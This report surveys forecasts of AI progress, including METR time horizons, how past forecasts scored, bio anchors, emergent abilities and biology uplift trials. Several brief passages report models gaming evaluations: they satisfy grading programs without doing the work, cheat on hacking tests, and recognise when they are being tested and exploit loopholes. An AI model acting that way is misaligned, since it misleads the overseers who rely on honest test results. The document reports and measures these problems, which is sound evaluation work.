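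The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A model's chance of success at tasks near its horizon also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

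In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared how fast the horizon had doubled in different periods:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-run trend | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | About 135 days | 6.5 times |

OpenAI's release of the first reasoning model in September 2024 sped up progress, but ryan_greenblatt saw no very large jump. A later fit supports the faster rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary, gives METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, so even the slow end is well short of 210 days.

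### Running out of hard tasks

METR's estimates have become less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the 2025 rate of improvement, models would take about 16 months to get from the bottom of that interval to the top.

The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, METR also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on the longest tasks illegitimate, because models can satisfy the marking program without doing the work.

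The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the 2025 rate. A constant error of this kind shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so it matters little for measuring the pace of progress but a lot for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

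The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, longer tasks are harder in the way METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

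Leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so the scale may account for some of the rapid growth in those years. It doesn't explain well the even faster growth in 2025, when the best models had horizons above 30 minutes.

METR published a new version in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities that could speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The trend line is thus best established for work that a program can mark,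 and a dangerous ability may also depend on other skills.

### A steeper slope or a plateau?

Ho and colleagues' combined scale, which Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, also shows progress speeding up. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of leading models and found that the fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. The leading models gained 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as much.

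This agrees with the time horizon, but the test often gives false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes for further study. The estimated date of the change is also several months before the first reasoning model, so it is weak evidence that reasoning models alone caused the change.

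An acceleration of this size would barely show up under AI Impacts' method. At double speed, models gain one year on the old trend every year, so they would need a decade to build a ten-year lead. Developers and governments would feel the effect much sooner, because models would reach each remaining threshold in half the expected time.

The slope may have changed again since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. That would be a planned advance, since developers have openly tried to automate their work. Outsiders can check little of the evidence, because Anthropic blacked out most of the information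 that METR had found most useful in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Other researchers drew the opposite conclusion from METR's earlier data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On that curve, growth began to slow in June 2025. The S-curve fitted the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

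That comparison favours the S-curve because of how each side measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues used the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a 100-minute horizon counts 10,000 times as much as one on a one-minute horizon, and a handful of recent models largely determine the fit. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show that a plateau is plausible, not certain. METR objects to S-curves because tiny differences in the data can produce completely different ceilings while growth is still exponential.

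Results from later models are evidence against the plateau. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which suggests a ceiling of less than five hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling even at the lower bound of its confidence interval. Ge and colleagues also built a more complicated model, in which growth flattens from about July 2026. METR's November update shows no sign of flattening on tasks that a program can grade.

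### When detours average out

Their more complicated model is still useful because it shows how a series of separate discoveries can produce a smooth trend. It treats ability as the product of several technologies, such as basic language modelling and trained reasoning. Each one grows exponentially at first and then levels off. When technologies multiply, their growth rates add up. Suppose that three technologies each add 50 percentage points to the yearly growth rate of ability, measured on a logarithmic scale. If one levels off, the total falls from 150 to 100. If a new technology replaces it at the same time, the total returns to 150 and the trend stays straight, even if nobody could have named it in advance.

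Unplanned advances average out in this way if they arrive fairly often and none is much more important than the rest. Computer hardware is the best example. Its performance kept improving at a steady rate while engineers replaced one underlying technology with another. A forecaster who extends such a trend assumes that new discoveries will keep arriving, and Ge and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees this.

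The slope of a trend changes when a discovery does more than replace older sources of progress that are running out. High-temperature superconductors opened up a family of materials, and the record superconducting temperature rose from about 30 to 125 kelvin within two years. Reasoning models seem to have done something similar for programming and mathematics. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore consider that faster progress may follow, rather than assume the old rate will resume.

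Large jumps seem to need unusual circumstances. Nuclear weapons drew on a source of energy far more concentrated than any chemical reaction. Aeroplanes and missiles had to reach a minimum range before they counted. The *Great Eastern* was so large mainly because its designer wanted to build a huge ship. Software is easier to change than any of these, and an AI developer that trains a model for a neglected skill may find that the model already has much of the necessary ability.

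A combined measure can hide a jump of this kind. If one of 38 benchmarks rises from 10% to 90% while the others stay the same, their simple average rises by only about two points. Smooth general progress in AI is therefore good evidence about when models will become more capable overall, but weak evidence about a narrow dangerous ability. To anticipate that ability, a forecaster would have to measure the ability itself and whatever still prevents models from using it.

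## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Researchers have been scoring forecasts of AI progress since 2021. Most forecasters underestimated progress, and their largest errors were in mathematics. Forecasts one year ahead were more accurate, especially those that extended a recent trend, but it was not always clear which trend to extend.

### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Participants forecast the best score any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years, and the forecasting company Hypermind paid them for accuracy. The hardest benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them.

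| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had collectively considered 90% likely. On MATH, models had almost reached the 52% that forecasters expected for 2025. The miss looked worse because Google happened to publish the winning result on the day of the deadline. The prizes were also small, about $20 per forecaster for each question. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which gave only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score even by 2026.

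Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best that year. Superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, did not improve in the same way. Sarma and colleagues note that this group continued to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

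Those superforecasters had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

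| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

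Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than continuing the trend.

Both formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that predicting no change can look good until something changes, and gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Suppose forecasters lose points equal to the square of their error. After 20 years without a catastrophe, someone who always says 0% has lost nothing, while someone who always says 2% has lost 0.008 points, so the better forecaster has the worse score. This reverses only when the catastrophe happens and the first forecaster loses 1 point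 and the second loses 0.96, by which time it is too late to act on the forecast.

### A good year for trend forecasts

At the turn of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what the year would bring. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the answers, describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually bullish. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. On four of the five benchmarks, they came reasonably close:

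| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

On the fifth, which tests hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low.

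The FrontierMath forecast is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was still open. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, so people who answered after the announcement already knew about more than half of the year's gain. The RE-Bench forecast is better evidence because o3 had barely changed the best score on that benchmark, although the final result covers only five of the seven problems.

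Forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date, but this explains little of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

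Accuracy over one year is also little help in choosing between views of the distant future. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than other respondents but were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and the probability they gave to a global catastrophe.

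### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, LEAP, which began in the summer of 2025. Its researchers ask 339 experts for precise forecasts every month and put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecasts were clearly too low, but a reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four leading models had previously solved one each.

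The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's June update, covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast how long the time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The update also reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

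The experts' forecasts suggest that they expected the horizon to grow at its long-run pace. To get from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, it would have to double about every 216 days. The long-run doubling time is 210 days, while the estimate for models since 2023 is 129 days. At that faster pace, the horizon would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year.

The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Even at the long-run pace, AI would reach it in September 2027. Both groups therefore expected progress to slow, unless they doubted that METR could measure such a long horizon.

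The panel has raised its expectations of AI progress since 2025, the superforecasters more than the experts. It is too early to score their forecasts of when AI will outperform most professionals at almost all non-physical work. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

### Mathematics

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reports that he had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

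Todd's forecast was also lower than the one AI Digest's respondents had made months earlier, even though theirs was for a date a year sooner. The respondents' enthusiasm about AI led them to a more accurate forecast here than the panel reached with its expertise.

Forecasts about new mathematics were off by far more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems in 2000. The median answer to the survey question was about 2054.

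In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem and perhaps the most famous question in mathematics, was also proved with AI.

Later forecasts were not much better. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, or about four percentage points a year if spread evenly. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

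One surprising result counts heavily against the 5% forecast, because the outcome would have been ten times as likely under a forecast of 50%. It does not prove the 5% forecast wrong, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

Todd says he overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. He misjudged what a rising score meant, and extrapolating the score more accurately would not have corrected that mistake. A few people did foresee the result, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

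### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra made the longest-range forecast whose inputs researchers can now check. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when developers would have that much. Her figure for computing power was a weighted average of several guesses, known as biological anchors, based on quantities such as the computation a human brain performs.

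Cotra's model gave a median date in the early 2050s. The date depended on effective computing power, which combines how much computation developers can afford with how efficiently they use it. If developers learn to get the same result with half the computation, their effective computing power doubles.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, compares the inputs to Cotra's model with later measurements. The model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson projected that effective computing power would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

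Cotra's figure came mainly from a single study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a broad ability than on a narrow test that many people were trying to do better on. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

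Effective computing power takes nearly 22 years to increase by a factor of a trillion if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. Correcting the algorithms figure alone brings the time down to about 13 years, which accounts for most of the difference. When another analyst, John Crox, put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

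Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She also varied her assumptions to see how much the date changed, but still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. The retrospective suggests she might have done better by giving each growth rate a range instead of a single value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had objected to the model on different grounds. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That would have been a good example of forecasters missing a breakthrough, but according to the retrospective, no such break occurred, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was too small a change to explain the error. Yudkowsky was closer to right about timing, because he thought human-level AI would come sooner than the model implied, whether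 through existing methods or new ones.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known predictions have instead overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which four failed: that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and that by 2025 it would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and be smarter than any human. The fifth, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, came true. The anonymous site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so the 20% success rate does not describe forecasters in general.

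Todd judges the heads of AI companies less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that its authors considered the single most likely course of events, has also held up better than most forecasts. By their own assessment, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as they described.

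Forecasters have overestimated change more in some areas than in others. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts. The experts' dates were reasonable overall, but progress was slower than they expected in robotics and games, and faster in language and programming. In Steinhardt's contest, models fell short of the forecast only on the benchmark with altered images, which measures how well a model resists attack. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as their country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

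Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is a large exception to their apparent tendency to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects on the world. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* had its largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

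### Wrong slopes, wrong scales and missing methods

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it can represent about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, going from 10% to 20% is 0.81, and going from 10% to 12% is 0.20.

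FrontierMath shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose that at the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, a forecaster drew a line from the score a year earlier and extended it by nine months. The forecaster had to choose a scale, and also whether to start from the 2% that models scored just before o3 or the 24% that o3 scored:

| Starting score, end of 2024 | Straight line | Log-odds line |
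|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 55% |

The result was 94%. Only a forecaster who used the log-odds scale and included the jump in the trend would have come close. Switching to log-odds helps very little if the trend line starts after the jump.

Lines through two points are crude, and it is easy to pick the best one in hindsight. At the end of 2025, a reasonable person could have treated o3 as a one-off jump and started the line from 24%. Still, the example fits the pattern in AI Impacts' historical data, in which a jump often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

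The 2022 result on the MATH benchmark is one of the better examples of an unplanned discovery upsetting a forecast, though planned work contributed at least as much to the forecasters' error. Google's Minerva, which achieved the result, wrote out its working, a technique that GPT-3 users had stumbled on in 2020. The best-known paper on the technique appeared only after Steinhardt's forecasting contest had begun. But PaLM, the model from which Google built Minerva, scored just 8.8% on MATH even when it wrote out its working. Further training on mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%, and choosing the most common of many answers raised it to 50.3%. Google made both changes to improve the model's mathematics.

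The olympiad result also depended on methods that few people had in mind in 2022, when superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance. Developers had since trained models to reason by rewarding correct answers, a method that was planned but new to most forecasters. Unplanned discoveries explain even less of the other large misses. Cotra used a growth rate that was too low from the start. The revenue forecasts failed because customers spent more than expected, and LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon followed a trend that was already out of date.

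There is also a statistical reason to doubt that accidents are the main cause of the misses. Forecasters who know that lucky discoveries happen can allow for an average number of them, so their forecasts should be too low in years with many discoveries and too high in years with few. Forecasts for mathematics were too low in 2022, 2025 and 2026, so forecasters probably made the same mistake each time. This argument is weaker because the misses are not independent. A single method such as reasoning can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so a long list of misses may contain only a few separate surprises.

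On this evidence, unplanned discoveries explain less than half of the forecasting error, perhaps much less. Forecasters could have removed much of the rest by choosing better slopes and scales, without guessing the next invention. However, the scored questions cover only things that somebody thought to ask about, so the record would omit an ability that nobody imagined. An unplanned discovery would do the most damage if it led to such an ability.

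### Can AI systems do better?

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Developers usually start with an ordinary language model and add a program that has it search for evidence, weigh arguments and settle on a probability. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people extending trends had long predicted such systems would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. That prediction looks accurate so far.

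ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and on questions from prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters.

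However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is far too small to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

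In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but his new view is consistent with the contest results.

These results don't show that AI systems can predict inventions. Alexander calls AI progress an anomaly, a field where forecasting techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, and both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it. Both gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Problem would be solved. Some experts he spoke to doubt the anomaly is real, and the misses are correlated enough that they could be right.

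New inventions may be harder for AI systems to forecast. They can look up hundreds of similar cases when forecasting an election or a share price, but a new method has few close precedents, and the people who know most about it may be keeping it secret. Much of what AI systems read about AI also comes from human experts, so they could easily pick up the experts' habit of underestimating progress. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, than on ordinary ones. Questions about inventions are often conditional, such as "What could this model do if someone found a better way to train it?"

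The low price of AI forecasts may turn out to be a greater advantage than their accuracy. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so people ask them only a few questions. A developer could have AI systems assess thousands of possible hidden abilities, like GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic, before releasing a model. But the AI systems would also have to come up with most of those possibilities, and so far models have been weak at anticipating concrete new approaches.

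## Do benchmark scores tell us when a dangerous ability will arrive?

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about when a model becomes dangerous. Serious harm usually takes many steps, and a model can do well on each of them long before it can complete the whole sequence.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose that breaking into a network takes 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Raising its accuracy on each step by nine percentage points, to 99%, raises its success rate on the whole attack by 70 points, to 82%.

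In the invented hacking benchmark, the odds of success quadrupled every year. Applying that growth rate to single steps gives:

| End of year | Odds of success on one step | Success on one step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 30% |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 92% |

Accuracy on single steps follows a straight line on the log-odds scale, so a forecaster who tracked it would see nothing unusual. A forecaster with a benchmark of 200 whole attacks would see no successes at the end of year one, about two at the end of year two and about 60 at the end of year three. Converting these scores to log-odds would not help much, because a score of zero has no finite log-odds and the two successes could easily have been none or five by chance.

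Tracking how often a model completes single steps gives earlier warning, but only if forecasters know how many steps the attack needs. At the end of year two, the model would complete a third of five-step attacks, but even two years later it would complete only a fifth of 100-step attacks.

In real tasks, one very hard step can block the whole attack, but a model may also be able to recover from mistakes. Suppose it fails one step in ten but always notices the failure and gets a second try with the same chance of success. It then completes 99% of the steps, and its success rate on the whole attack rises from 12% to 82%, although the model itself has not improved.

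### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether large models gain abilities suddenly, and much of the argument depends on this arithmetic. Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On MMLU, for example, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

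Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. They found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher rule.

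The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that smaller models were assigning higher probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed at chance. Wei later defended all-or-nothing scoring, arguing that a sum with most of its digits right is still wrong. Some jumps also seem to remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when scored with a finer measure.

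Wei's defence works well for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps has not broken in. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is still useful to forecasters, who can look for a finer measure and watch that instead. But they have to choose the measure before the jump and know what value of it makes the whole task possible.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument deals only with abilities that appear suddenly, whereas the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also uses "emergent" for abilities that nobody expected. In that report, Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

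### Ability that appears after the test

A forecaster also needs to know how capable models are today. A test leaves this uncertain because someone may later find prompts or tools that draw out more of a model's ability, as GPT-3's users did.

Testers can often change a model's score just by letting it work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in mid-2026 that standard tests limit how much computation an AI agent can use. Raising the limit changed how capable the models looked and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A trend line fitted to tests with a low limit may therefore have the wrong slope as well as the wrong level.

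A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can add safeguards when somebody discovers a better way to use it. The developer loses that option once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that other people need to run a copy. In July 2026 the institute found that recent models with published weights were about as good at hacking as the best models with unpublished weights released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

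Scores can also be too high. The institute found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a tester has to check how a model succeeded before counting the success.

### An exam and a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of written problems about virology experiments that have gone wrong. In 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the test. The median answer was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

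The experts considered this score an important warning sign and expected it to be at least five years away. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists.

A model that solves written problems may or may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading AI models, including o3, with the developers' filters for dangerous requests turned off. The rest could use the internet but not AI.

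Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Novices have done much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to more than 17%, which multiplied the odds of a right answer by about four. The three results fit together once it is clear what each one measures:

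| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | A model's written answers | o3 matched a top team of virologists |
| Computer-based tasks | Novices' answers, with and without AI | More than 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| Laboratory trial | Novices' practical work, with and without AI | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

The benefit seems to disappear when people move from the screen to the lab. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices cannot tell when a model is wrong and do not know what to ask next. Much laboratory skill is also easier to learn by watching than by reading, which may be why people preferred YouTube. But 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to the model, so better training might have helped them. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

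### How reassuring is the trial?

The trial was less sensitive than its designers had planned because few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They recommend trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase in success. By that standard, the laboratory trial is fairly reassuring. Its 95% confidence interval for completing the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without AI, which includes a doubling but not a fivefold increase.

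The final results also leave out some partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 stages, and people with AI had a higher completion rate than people without it at 21 of them. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the data were also consistent with no benefit.

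The same arithmetic applies here as in the 20-step attack. Small gains at many stages did not raise the completion rate because later tasks stopped most people in both groups. If a newer model helped people past those tasks, the rate could rise quickly, and signs of that rise would have appeared in the finer measure but not in the 2025 completion rate.

### Forecasts of the trial

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before they knew it:

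| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

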